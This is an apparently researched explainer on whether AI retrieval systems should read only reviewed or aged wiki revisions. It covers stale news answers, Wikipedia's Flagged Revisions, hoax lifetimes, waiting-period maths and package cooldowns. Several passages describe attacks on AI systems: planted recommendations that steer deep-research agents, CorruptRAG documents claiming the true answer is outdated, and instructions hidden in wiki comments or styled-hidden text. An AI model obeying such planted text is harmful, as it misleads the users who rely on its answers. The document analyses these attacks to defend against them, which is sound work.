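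The order of the passages also changed the results, though not in the same way for every model. With the outdated passage and two irrelevant ones present, Llama 3.1 70B gave 88.0% perfect answers when the newest passage came first and 74.4% when it came last. Qwen did better with the newest passage last (61.7%) than first (40.8%). A designer would have to test the order on the model in use.

Ranking older text lower had a different drawback, since it removed some current answers from the results along with outdated ones. In the test search engine, a penalty for age reduced the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a document containing the current answer from 87% to 70%. Many old pages are still right, so age is an imperfect sign that a fact has changed.

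The outdated passage did the most damage when it was the only relevant one. The models then often gave a confident wrong answer, whereas with neither the old nor the new fact they more often responded with some form of "I don't know". A system that reads only approved text has just the outdated passage when a question depends on a pending edit, so it might give a safer answer with no page at all.

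The exact percentages may not apply to current products. Ouyang and colleagues used models released in 2024, with at most 70 billion parameters. Their outdated passages came from earlier versions of the same articles, so old and new text were nearly identical, which probably makes them harder to tell apart than two separate news reports. Approved and pending revisions of a page are also nearly identical, so the test resembles retrieval from reviewed pages in this respect.

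### How often assistants give outdated news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC audited how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and major accuracy issues in 20% (EBU, 2025). Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes a Polish replication with similar results.

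The 20% includes both outdated information and details that the assistants invented, so it isn't an estimate of stale answers. Some answers were clearly stale, though. For example, Copilot gave results for Portugal's parliamentary elections that left out the May 2025 vote, according to Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked at timeliness separately by putting the same 22 questions to five models every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports many accurate answers, but also outdated information that the chatbots presented as current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* gives examples. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.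 Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the weekly rate of support for asylum seekers, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

A review queue of a few hours or days can't explain an answer that is more than a year out of date. The models may have answered from their training data, or the retriever may have found an old page. Either way, a system would make some of these mistakes even if the newest revision of every page were available. If an assistant gives stale answers to 3% of questions with live text and 4% with reviewed text, the restriction has added one percentage point, and fixing the other three requires something other than lifting it.

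Publishing a correction may not be enough to make every answer right either. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and some repeated the misinformation even after the charity had published its fact checks.

### Stale answers, stated dates and refusals

If the system's text doesn't include the latest fact, the user may get a confident but outdated answer, an answer that gives the date of its information, or a refusal. HoH scores a harmful answer as −1 and a missing one as 0. This is a reasonable default for a benchmark, but how bad each outcome is depends on what the user intends to do.

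A stale answer stated confidently gives the user no reason to check it. EBU and BBC cite a survey in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Assistants also seem unlikely to protect users by declining to answer. Reporter.gr notes that none of the assistants in the EBU and BBC audit refused a question, unlike in the BBC's earlier study. Designers who want an assistant to refuse some questions will probably have to build that in.

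Stating a date lets users decide whether to look elsewhere. For answers from retrieved text, it should be the date of the revision the system read. A model may instead give the end of its training data, which is unrelated to the age of the page. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a way to find where a model's knowledge really ends, which matters when retrieval finds nothing and the model answers from memory. It uses 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered accurately before the press reported the events, such as when the actor Adan Canto died, and looks for the dates at which a model's accuracy shifts.

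If a manufacturer recalls a batch of heart tablets at nine in the morning and a patient asks at eleven whether they are safe, a confident "yes" based on yesterday's page could injure the patient. An answer that gives the page's date is better, but a worried patient may not realise that the date matters. It would be safer for the AI to decline to say whether the batch is safe and send the patient to the regulator's list of recalls. It should decline only on that point, because a patient who gets no help at all might stop taking a medicine they need.

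On election night, most people who ask for the result know that votes are still being counted, so a partial count marked with its date is useful even when it is an hour old. Without the date, someone could read the same count and think the race is over. For users, the main loss from a refusal is the time it takes to open a news site. Stale information about voting is worse, because someone who goes to a polling station that has moved may not reach the new one before it closes.

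For most questions about a biography, refusing to answer would do more harm than giving a stale answer. A goal count that is one too low will harm few users, while refusing to discuss the player until a reviewer approves the edit would withhold a whole page of correct information. A stale answer matters more if the person has recently died, particularly if the user is about to publish something or write to the family. The designer may therefore want to treat some facts differently from others, even on the same page.

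### Labelling a sample of one's own questions

A designer can't get the share of questions that need newer text from published figures. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which the EBU cites, found that 7% of people who follow news online use AI assistants for it. That is a share of people rather than questions, and an assistant's users may ask about the news once a month or all day. The designer has to label questions from the system's own log. The log used to measure review lag is a good place to start if it saved the text of both revisions.

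1. Run retrieval twice for each logged question, once with the newest text available at that moment and once with the text the policy would have allowed. Include new articles that nobody had reviewed. If both runs return the same passages, the restriction can't have changed what the model read, so count the question but don't label it.
2. Draw a random sample from the remaining questions, repeats included, and sample ordinary weeks and weeks with major news separately.
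3. Have two people label each question without seeing the system's answers. They should choose one of the four classes, find the answer that was right when the user asked, and note when it first became available. They will need dated sources, since today's page may have moved on.
4. Mark whether the right answer was in the allowed text, only in the newest text, or in neither. "Neither" means that the page itself was late or the retriever missed it, and faster review wouldn't have helped. If the newest text contained a hoax, mark that separately, because the restriction may have prevented an error.
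5. Have the model answer from each set of passages, and label both answers as right, stale, dated, refused or otherwise wrong.
6. Record what the user could lose through each error, using a short scale such as "nothing much", "time or money" and "health, safety or a vote". Report these groups separately, since a thousand wrong goal counts can hide one missed recall.
7. Multiply the share of extra errors in the sample by the share of all questions from which the sample came. Suppose the two runs differ for 3% of questions, and in 60 of 400 labelled cases (15%) only the answer from the allowed text is stale, missing or refused. The freshness cost is then 0.03 × 0.15 = 0.0045, or 45 questions in 10,000.

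With 400 labels, the 15% has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 19%, so the final figure could be from about 35 to 56 in 10,000. If the designer had labelled 400 questions from the whole log, only about two would have shown the problem, which is too few for a useful estimate. The interval assumes that the questions are independent. If 50 of the 60 cases were about one person's death, the sample mostly shows how the system handled that day, and the designer needs data from more days before applying the figure to the rest of the year.

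## What review and delay keep out, and what they let through

Whether 45 extra stale, missing or refused answers in 10,000 are acceptable depends on how many false answers the restriction prevents. The best evidence comes from Wikipedia editions that adopted Flagged Revisions, though it concerns what readers could see on the page, not what AI systems told their users.

### What changed when 17 editions switched on review

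In a 2022 study, Tran and colleagues compared the 12 months before and after each of 17 Wikipedia editions enabled Flagged Revisions. The editions ranged from German to Interlingua, a constructed language. The researchers excluded seven other editions that used the system because those editions had very little editing or incomplete records of when edits became public. Their main measure was the monthly number of publicly visible edits that were later reverted.

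The study used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line to the months before a change and another to the months after. The jump between the two lines at the time of the change is the estimated effect. The model gave each edition its own earlier trend, so a decline in vandalism that had already begun wouldn't inflate the estimate. The study had no comparison group of wikis without the software, but the editions adopted it at different times, so an outside cause would have had to coincide with adoption repeatedly to explain the results.

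German Wikipedia receives far more edits than the Interlingua edition, so Tran and colleagues measured the jumps in standard deviations, which describe how far a wiki's monthly count typically lies from its average. Asterisks mark the results they report as significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Editors | Reverted edits the public had seen | All reverted edits | Share of edits reverted | Number of edits |
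|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not logged in | −1.78* | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.63 |
| Registered, first edits | −1.76* | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Registered, returning | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| All | −1.27* | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.32 |

A fall of 1.78 standard deviations is very large, but it doesn't translate into a percentage. Suppose a wiki has 100 visible bad edits a month for the 12 months before the switch and 10 a month for the 12 months after. The average is 55 and the standard deviation is 45, so the fall of 90 equals two standard deviations. A fall from 100 to 90 would also equal two standard deviations, because the standard deviation would be only 5. Two is about the maximum for a wiki whose counts are otherwise steady. The result therefore shows that the drop was abrupt and consistent across editions, but not whether review hid half of the bad edits or nearly all of them.

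Part of the drop also follows from how the software works, because a pending edit that a reviewer reverts is never counted as a visible bad edit. But if reviewers had approved almost everything and left others to clean up afterwards, the bad edits would have been visible until somebody reverted them, and the count would have stayed high. So reviewers seem to have caught many of the edits that the community would have reverted anyway.

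The figures from before and after the switch both leave out bad edits that nobody reverted, such as a false birthplace that a reviewer approved and no one noticed. Tran and colleagues also worked from pages that still existed when they collected the data, which excludes hoax articles that administrators had already deleted.

The software automatically approved many edits by returning registered editors, who showed no significant change. Reading reviewed revisions does little to protect an AI system from a falsehood that a trusted account has saved, and an attacker can earn trusted status.

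### Did people submit fewer bad edits?

The study found little sign that vandals gave up once Flagged Revisions stopped their edits from appearing, though some supporters had hoped they would. The share of edits that were reverted hardly changed in any group. The total number of reverted edits from logged-out editors fell by 0.54 standard deviations, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A system that requests the newest revision from a wiki with review would therefore encounter about the same proportion of bad edits as before review was introduced.

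Logged-out editors contributed less. Tran and colleagues describe the drop of 0.63 standard deviations as not significant after correction, but its p-value of 0.003 is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625. It is probably safer to treat the drop as real. The drop could matter for freshness because anonymous editors are among the first to record deaths. First-time registered editors made about as many edits as before. Newcomers became slightly less likely to return for a second editing session within 60 days. For registered newcomers whose first edit never appeared, the modeled return rate was 67% before the switch, with a reduction of 2%.

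These small or absent effects do not prove that review changes nothing else. The model had an 80% chance of detecting a jump of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

Reverts of edits by logged-out editors rose sharply in the month when an edition enabled the system. The software had queued old edits along with new ones, and reviewers reverted many of them. Some of those edits had presumably been public for a long time without anyone objecting. A waiting period would have let them through because it depends on someone happening to notice a problem, whereas a review queue requires someone to check the edits.

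### What an approval certifies

German Wikipedia defines a reviewed version, as quoted in a Saarland University handout, as one that a regular author has looked through without finding obvious vandalism. Under this definition, the review does not amount to an expert check.

English Wikipedia has a similar standard for Pending Changes. According to its page on reviewing them, reviewers should generally refuse an edit that breaks the policy on living people, contains vandalism or nonsense, obviously infringes copyright, or includes threats, personal attacks or libel. Reviewers take no responsibility for whether the edit is correct. If someone changes a figure without giving a new source, the reviewer should check whether the existing source has changed, and may search for another. A reviewer who finds no support for the new figure, but has no good reason to suspect vandalism, can still accept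 the edit.

A false death report about a living person breaks the first of these rules, so an attentive reviewer should stop it. A plausible change to a company's founding date could get through. A sentence that praises a product could also get through, because the guideline leaves neutrality and sourcing problems to the reviewer's discretion. Other editors may fix such edits later, but an AI system could read them as reviewed text before then.

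A revision can also stay approved after editors have rejected its text. The guideline advises against removing the mark from an automatically accepted revision, even one that contained vandalism, because editors can correct the page instead. That makes sense for human readers, who see the corrected version. But a company that stores reviewed revisions could keep the vandalised one, still marked as approved, so it should check whether editors have reverted a revision since its approval.

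The guideline doesn't mention text that readers can't see or instructions aimed at AI systems. Reviewers usually work from a *diff*, which shows what changed in the page's source between two revisions. An instruction hidden in a source comment would appear in the diff, and a careful reviewer would probably find it odd, but a reviewer who looked only at the finished page would miss it. The diff is less helpful when an edit adds a template, because the template's text is stored on another page.

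Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on the format the system fetches. The raw source of a wiki page includes comments. The finished web page leaves them out but can still contain words that its styling hides, and a program that strips the styling would pass those words to the model. A designer can reduce this risk by giving the model only the text that a browser would display. Delay is weak protection against hidden text, because ordinary readers can't see it and so have no reason to revert the edit.

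### How long bad edits last

The false death reports about Kennedy, Byrd and Altman lasted between 4 and 42 minutes, which seems normal for obvious vandalism. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) cites 2004 research by Viégas and colleagues, which found that volunteers repaired most vandalism within minutes.

Hoax articles, which are false from the start, can last longer. In a 2016 study by Kumar and colleagues, summarised in the same paper, Wikipedia's editors detected 92% of hoaxes within a day, but 1% lasted more than a year. So about one in eight of the hoaxes that got through the first day was still there a year later. The longer a hoax had gone undetected, the more likely it was to remain so. Most of the benefit of a waiting period therefore comes early, and lengthening it from a day to a month would catch relatively few more hoaxes.

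*False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018) describes the same study but measures time from when a volunteer "patrolled" the new article, a first check much like the approval of an edit. Editors identified 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that check. All of the hoaxes had passed it, which is a reason not to rely on a single approval. The share of hoaxes that survive for a long time is probably larger than these figures suggest, because Kumar and colleagues could study only hoaxes that somebody eventually found.

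Most hoaxes that survived at least a week had few readers. Their median was 3 views a day, compared with 3.5 for similar genuine articles, although 1% had at least 100. Low traffic is less reassuring for an AI system, because if someone asks about an obscure battle and the only page about it is a hoax, the retriever will probably return that page however few people have visited it.

The hoaxes that survive look like good articles. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a collection of 311 hoax articles, describes them as generally well written and in line with Wikipedia's guidelines on structure. On Chinese Wikipedia, one editor created hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade, until 2022.

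Treating review and delay as independent filters is risky because it probably greatly overstates their combined protection. If each independently stopped 90% of bad edits, using both would let through only 1%. But an obvious insult that a reviewer would easily refuse would also disappear quickly without review, and a well-written falsehood can get past both. The exception is inconspicuous, older mistakes that a reviewer finds only because the queue forces a second look.

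### Tests on AI systems

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether reading only reviewed revisions, or only text that has survived a waiting period, reduces the poisoned text in an AI system's answers. The case for either rule as a RAG defence is an inference from the history of wikis. Researchers have tested many other defences, and some of their results help show how far that inference holds.

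*ToxicRAG* (2026) reviews the main kinds of defense against planted documents. Some filter out passages with unusual wording or too much similarity to other text. Others rewrite the search query, retrieve more passages so that one planted document has less influence, compare passages for consistency, or trace suspicious sources. The review does not include a rule based on whether a page has been approved or how old a change is.

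There is a good argument for trying to filter pages by their history. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes a different defence, points out that attackers write planted documents to be relevant, fluent and plausible, so a filter that examines only the wording relies on evidence the attacker controls. A page's history includes evidence the attacker doesn't write, such as whether another person approved the change or left it in place.

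Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) show in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* how badly a filter based on wording can fail. They studied AI agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. Without changing any real page, their software intercepted the search results and added a short recommendation for something fictitious, such as a restaurant, as if a stranger had posted it on a page that anyone can contribute to. When about 13 planted words on one page reached the agent, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the fictitious item, depending on the system.

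The planted text was more fluent than genuine posts, so a filter for odd-looking language would have discarded the wrong passages. Checking the finished reports didn't work either, because a poisoned report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled each other.

These experiments start with the planted text already on the page, so Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long such posts would survive moderation, which is where review or delay would act. With one planted page, a system called Co-STORM mentioned the fictitious item in 30.7% of all reports. If reviewers refused nine in ten such additions, and the ones they passed were no more persuasive than the rest, that figure would fall to about 3%. The nine-in-ten rate is hypothetical, and the planted sentences are harder to refuse than an insult because they imitate ordinary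 contributions.

For shopping advice, even perfect review on Wikipedia would also leave nearly all of the user-written text unprotected. Reddit supplied more than half of the user-written pages that each system retrieved in this study. Wikipedia and four other platforms were counted together as "other" and made up at most about 1.6% of all retrieved pages. Zhang and colleagues chose topics such as restaurants and cancelling a subscription because people value community advice on them, so an assistant that mostly answers encyclopedic questions would use Wikipedia more.

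The closest Zhang and colleagues came to testing a restriction was blocking eight large user-written sites entirely, including Wikipedia. This stopped the attack on those sites. Co-STORM then retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The drop is small, but they caution that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes. They also did not measure how many answers became out of date, so the result provides little evidence about freshness.

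The study that comes closest to testing an age rule favours newer text. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official medical, legal, software or platform guidance had changed. They call it "poisoning" when a genuine but outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer, even though nobody planted the document. In a medical test with no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of the answers it had got right without retrieval, and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their existing knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

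Ahmed and colleagues then gave models one current and two outdated documents and ranked the documents partly by date. With accurate dates, this reduced the harm by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in medicine and law. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document. They did not include planted falsehoods, which can exploit a preference for new text. *ToxicRAG* describes an attack called CorruptRAG, which inserts a document saying that the true answer is outdated and the attacker's answer is current.

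In a separate test with 50 of the cases, changing only the stated date of the question did little to make models reject old guidance. Telling them when the guidance had stopped applying worked almost every time for the two largest models. A system restricted to reviewed text often can't supply that information, because the edit recording the change may still be waiting for approval.

Researchers could fairly easily test the version rules directly using a wiki's history. They could collect edits that volunteers reverted as false, along with true updates from the same pages, and write a question whose answer each edit changes. They could then ask the AI system each question as if at several times after the edit, giving it in turn the newest revision, the last reviewed revision and text that had survived an hour. Counting false and stale answers separately would show how many false answers each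 rule prevented and how many stale ones it caused. To test prompt injections, they could add instructions to a private copy of the wiki and have experienced reviewers check them among ordinary edits. The historical part of the test would still make both rules look somewhat better than they are, because it could include only falsehoods that somebody had caught.

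## Choosing how long to wait: a worked calculation

A longer waiting period keeps out more bad edits but makes more answers stale. From a few measured rates, a designer can estimate both effects for any wait and look for the one that harms users least. The calculation also shows that a rule can keep 90% of bad edits out of the text an AI system retrieves and still leave users almost as likely to read a falsehood as before.

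### How fast a copy goes out of date

Suppose a fact changes at random, r times a day on average, and the system reads a copy of the page that is d days old. The copy is out of date if the fact has changed at least once in those d days. To find how likely that is, divide the d days into n intervals, each too short for more than one change. The chance of a change in any one interval is rd/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − rd/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches e^(−rd), where e is about 2.718. The chance that the copy is out of date is therefore

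1 − e^(−rd).

During a disaster, officials might revise the death toll 12 times a day. For a copy one hour old, rd is 12 × 1/24 = 0.5, so the copy is out of date 39% of the time. If a fact changes once a year, a copy one day old is out of date 0.27% of the time.

The formula comes from research on how search engines should refresh their copies of the web. Cho and Garcia-Molina derived it in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* and tested the assumption that pages change at random by fetching about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the prediction. But daily visits couldn't show how pages behave when they change several times a day, and those pages matter most for a wait of minutes or hours.

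A snapshot that a company replaces on a schedule gets older until the next replacement. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculated that copying a page as often as it changes keeps the copy up to date only 63% of the time. To reach 80%, the company has to copy the page about twice as often as it changes.

They also worked out how to divide a limited number of visits among pages. With five pages that change one to five times a day, and five visits a day to share among them, the best schedule never visited the page that changed most often, because a new copy would go out of date almost at once. This makes sense if every page matters equally, but an AI system's users may ask mostly about that page. A designer who relies on stored copies should therefore find out whether the schedule gives more weight to pages that people ask about.

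Under a review rule, the wait varies from edit to edit. The designer should apply the formula to each measured wait and average the results, because putting the mean wait into the formula can badly overstate staleness. In the earlier example, 99 edits waited an hour and one waited 30 days. For a fact that changes once a day, averaging the results shows that it is out of date about 5% of the time, while using the mean wait gives 29%.

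All of these figures assume that someone edits the page as soon as the fact changes, so they leave out any delay by editors.

### How much exposure a wait removes

Now suppose that bad edits arrive on a page at a rate of a per day, and that S(t) is the share of them still unreverted after t days. On average, people saved a × dt bad edits between t and t + dt days ago, and a share S(t) of those are still there. Adding up all ages gives the page's *exposure*, the average number of bad edits on the live page:

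a × ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

The integral equals the average lifetime of a bad edit. If bad edits arrive once every 100 days and last three days on average, exposure is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. An exposure this small is nearly equal to the chance that the page contains a bad edit when someone asks a question.

Waiting d days before using a snapshot does not by itself reduce average exposure, because the snapshot is a copy of what was then the live page.

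A waiting period helps because the software also checks what happened during the wait and drops any edit that somebody reverted. A bad edit then reaches the system only if it is at least d days old and still on the page, so the sum starts at d:

a × ∫ S(t) dt, from t = d to infinity.

This invented example shows how the formula works. One bad edit arrives every 100 days (a = 0.01). Ninety per cent of bad edits last 10 minutes on average, and the other 10% last 30 days on average. Lifetimes in both groups are exponentially distributed.

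| What the system reads | Bad edits that never reach it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Live page | 0% | 3.01% |
| Text that has survived 1 hour | 90% | 3.00% |
| Text that has survived 24 hours | 90% | 2.90% |
| Text that has survived 7 days | 92% | 2.38% |
| Text that has survived 30 days | 96% | 1.10% |

The one-hour wait stops 90% of the bad edits but removes only about 0.3% of the exposure. Out of 100 bad edits, the 90 short-lived ones are on the page for a total of 15 hours, while the 10 long-lived ones are there for a total of 300 days. A user who asks at a random moment is therefore 480 times as likely to see a long-lived one, and an hour's wait hardly affects those. Halving the exposure would take a wait of about three weeks.

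If the long-lived group didn't exist, the live page's exposure would be only about 0.006%, and a one-hour wait would remove more than 99% of it. So the designer needs to know how long the slowest reverts take. The median lifetime is little help, because it would be under 15 minutes with or without the long-lived group. The research on hoaxes that lasted more than a year suggests that real pages have such a group, but the designer has to measure its size on any particular set of pages.

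The calculation also assumes that the system applies a revert immediately. If reverts wait 24 hours like other changes, every bad edit that survives the first day stays in the system's text for a day after volunteers remove it. Exposure is then 2.998%, almost the same as on the live page. A designer should therefore apply a revert immediately if it restores text that has already completed the wait. A vandal could use this exception to remove a true update, but the user would then get older text rather than a new falsehood.

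### Finding the best wait

To combine the two curves, the designer has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Let C be the cost of a stale answer and P the cost of a poisoned one. The expected cost of a question after a wait of d days is

C × (1 − e^(−rd)) + P × a × ∫ S(t) dt, from t = d to infinity.

Here *a* should count only bad edits that would spoil the answer. That includes any hidden instruction, which could affect every answer drawn from the page.

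Each extra minute of waiting gives the fact more time to change, which increases the expected loss at the rate C × r × e^(−rd). It also gives volunteers more time to find bad edits, which reduces the expected loss at the rate P × a × S(d). The total is normally lowest where the two rates are equal. If C × r is already larger than P × a at zero wait, the system should usually read the live page.

With the invented bad edits from the previous example, the best waits are:

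| How often the fact changes | If a poisoned answer is 5 times as bad as a stale one | If it is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times a day | No wait | No wait |
| Once a week | No wait | 4 minutes |
| Once in 100 days | 22 minutes | 30 days |
| Once a year | 20 days | 65 days |
| Once in five years | 67 days | 110 days |

The best wait jumps from minutes to weeks as the fact in question changes more slowly. Volunteers remove nearly all the short-lived bad edits within about an hour, and waiting a few more hours would catch few of the remaining bad edits. Waiting longer than an hour is therefore worthwhile only if the fact changes slowly enough to allow a wait of weeks.

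The best wait depends on the page as much as on the question. Suppose a poisoned answer is five times as bad as a stale one, and every bad edit has an expected lifetime of 10 minutes. The best wait for a fact that changes once a year would then be 29 minutes instead of 20 days. A popular biography with many watchers may be close to this case, while an article about a village may not be. A designer could estimate S(t) separately for busy and quiet pages and check whether the results differ enough to justify separate waits.

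Costs can also reverse the order. For a question about a recalled medicine, C may be larger than P.

Even the best wait may lower the total expected loss too little to be worthwhile, so a designer should calculate the reduction as well as the wait before paying someone to build the software. For the fact that changes once in 100 days, a 22-minute wait lowers the loss by only about 0.1%, because most of the loss comes from long-lived bad edits that the wait doesn't stop. For the fact that changes once a year, the 20-day wait lowers the loss by 13%.

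### When the rates aren't constant

The formulas assume that changes are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that people ask questions at times unrelated to those changes. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) describes independent random changes and requests as still the most standard assumption in research on refreshing web copies. However, *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites early research by Brewington and Cybenko showing that most web pages change during US working hours, which is evidence against a constant rate.

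For an AI system, the larger problem is that people tend to ask about a fact when it is changing. Suppose a fact changes 12 times on one day in 100 and never on the other days. Its average rate is 0.12 changes a day, so the formula gives 0.5% stale answers for a one-hour wait. If half of all questions about the fact arrive on the busy day, about 20% of answers are actually stale, forty times the estimate.

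Bad edits cluster during news too. The same event attracts vandals, and one vandal may return several times, so the edits aren't independent. But with more readers, someone is likely to notice a bad edit sooner, and administrators may lock the page against new accounts. Exposure could therefore rise or fall on the day of the event, and a yearly average won't show which. A designer needs to estimate the rates separately for ordinary days and news days.

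### Replaying past questions

The designer can use the calculation to choose a few waits to try, then test them on real page histories without assuming constant rates. For each question in the log, the designer rebuilds the text that each rule would have served when the user asked it. Reasonable rules to compare are waits of 10 minutes, an hour, a day and a week, along with the live page, the last reviewed revision and a simple snapshot.

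The replay must use only what someone could have known when the user asked. If the user asked on Wednesday and a reviewer approved a revision on Friday, the replay must treat that revision as pending, even though the page history now marks it as reviewed. The waiting rule may drop a bad edit from Wednesday's text only if somebody had reverted it by then. If the program dropped every edit that volunteers ever reverted, even a one-minute wait would look almost perfect.

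The simplest way to apply the waiting rule is to choose whole revisions. The program takes the latest revision that is old enough and contains no change that somebody has already reverted. If the newest revision exactly restores an earlier text that had completed its wait, the program can use it immediately. Choosing whole revisions avoids having to remove one edit from beneath later ones, but it also holds back good edits that people made on top of a bad one.

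The designer then compares each answer with dated sources and counts how many were stale, poisoned or missing under each rule. The model's training data should end before the replay period, because later data may include how the events turned out. If the training data ends later, the designer should judge the retrieved passages instead of the answers. Multiplying each count by its cost and adding the results gives a total for each wait.

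Poisoned answers may be rare enough for an ordinary sample to miss. If 1,000 randomly chosen questions produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The designer can find more of them by drawing extra questions from times when the page contained an edit that someone later reverted, then weighting those cases by how common such times are. To find falsehoods that nobody caught, the designer should also have someone fact-check a small random sample of served pages.

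A wait that works well for one month may not suit the next, particularly if the first had a major news event. The designer should choose the wait using one part of the history and check it on another, with at least one news event in each.

### What to watch afterwards

People change what they ask about and volunteers change how fast they revert edits, so the designer has to keep measuring after the rule goes into use. A problem might not show up in overall accuracy, because most questions don't depend on recent text.

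| Measure | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of questions for which the served text differs from the newest revision | Users are asking more about current events |
| Median and 95th percentile age of withheld changes | Review has slowed, or one edit is blocking others |
| Share of withheld changes that volunteers never revert | The rule is mostly delaying good text |
| Questions answered from text that somebody later reverted as false | Bad edits are lasting longer than the wait |
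| Time between a revert and its appearance in the served text | A stored copy isn't updating |
| Stale, poisoned and missing answers in a weekly labelled sample | The balance of costs has shifted |

The fourth measure has to be updated later, since a volunteer may remove a falsehood months after the system first used it. If the designer counts only reverts made in the same week, the count will leave out the newest bad edits and the policy will look safer than it is. If the system stores the revision number with each answer, the designer can correct the figure as later reverts appear.

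The company would also benefit from agreeing in advance what result would change the wait. Otherwise, a single embarrassing hoax could lead it to choose a very long wait, even if the weekly sample showed that staleness does more harm.

### WikiTrust's choice of recent revisions

Wikipedia volunteers faced a similar problem when they prepared collections of articles for offline reading. Vandalism in an offline collection stays there until the reader gets a new edition, so the volunteers needed revisions that were both recent and clean. They used WikiTrust, a program that estimated how trustworthy each piece of text was.

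WikiTrust compared each edit with later revisions. *Detecting Wikipedia Vandalism using WikiTrust* (Adler, de Alfaro and Pye, 2010) reports that authors gained reputation when later editors kept their changes, and text gained reputation when several well-regarded authors revised it. Erik Möller of the Wikimedia Foundation said in The Signpost (2009) that the system could produce an automatic guess at the "best recent revision", which would be very useful for offline copies.

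The volunteers used the method for Version 0.8, which they released on 3 March 2011. Wikipedia's Version 1.0 Editorial Team says the program scored each revision by the edits remaining in it and chose the most trustworthy recent one. The result appeared to the team to be largely free of vandalism, but the team gives no error count or measure of how out of date the articles were. Problems with the code prevented Version 0.9, and the team later planned to bring revision selection back.

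With a fixed wait, an edit is accepted after the same time whether nobody has visited the page or hundreds of people have read it. WikiTrust used better evidence, since text became trusted only after someone had worked on the page and left that text in place. Text on a busy page could be trusted within hours, but correct text on a neglected page might never be. WikiTrust's method suits an offline collection, whose readers expect it to be old. For live answers, a designer would need some way to use good text on pages that nobody had edited since it was added.

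### Waiting periods for new software

Software developers widely adopted waiting periods in 2025 and 2026. Most programs depend on packages, which are code that other people publish in public registries, and automated tools can fetch a new version minutes after it appears. If an attacker steals a maintainer's password and publishes a malicious version, it can spread before anyone has examined it. Many tools therefore wait until a version reaches a minimum age before using it, and developers call this wait a *cooldown*.

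In some major attacks, the malicious versions were available for only a few hours. In September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other JavaScript packages with more than 2 billion downloads a week between them. They were available for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the registry for Python packages, gives precise times for two more:

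| Package | Upload to first report | Upload to removal |
|---|---|---|
| litellm | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min |

People downloaded the malicious litellm versions more than 119,000 times in that window. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of litellm installations fetch the latest version. A six-hour wait would have avoided all three attacks, but registries don't always respond that quickly. PyPI (2025) handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, so even a one-day wait would sometimes be too short.

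Tools differ in how long they wait. The code editor VS Code delays automatic updates to its extensions by two hours, while the security company Snyk waits 21 days before proposing an upgrade, according to *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026). pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, made one day its default in version 11. In July 2026, GitHub announced a three-day default for Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to developers (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

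Many projects probably didn't calculate their wait. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted a wait. Of the general delays these projects set, 64.3% were seven days. Warnings from automatic security checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. One such checker, zizmor, warns by default if the wait is shorter than seven days, which may partly explain why so many projects chose that length. Tanaka and colleagues say the effects of adopting a wait are still unknown.

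William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods in a November 2025 blog post, examined ten attacks and found that eight had windows of under a week. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports his estimate that waiting would reduce exposure by 80 to 90%. The estimate fits the share of attacks a week's wait would have stopped, but the share of harm prevented could be quite different. If the other two attacks reached many more users because they lasted longer, stopping the eight would remove much less than 80% of the exposure. GitHub also warns that waiting does little against a backdoor that an attacker leaves dormant.

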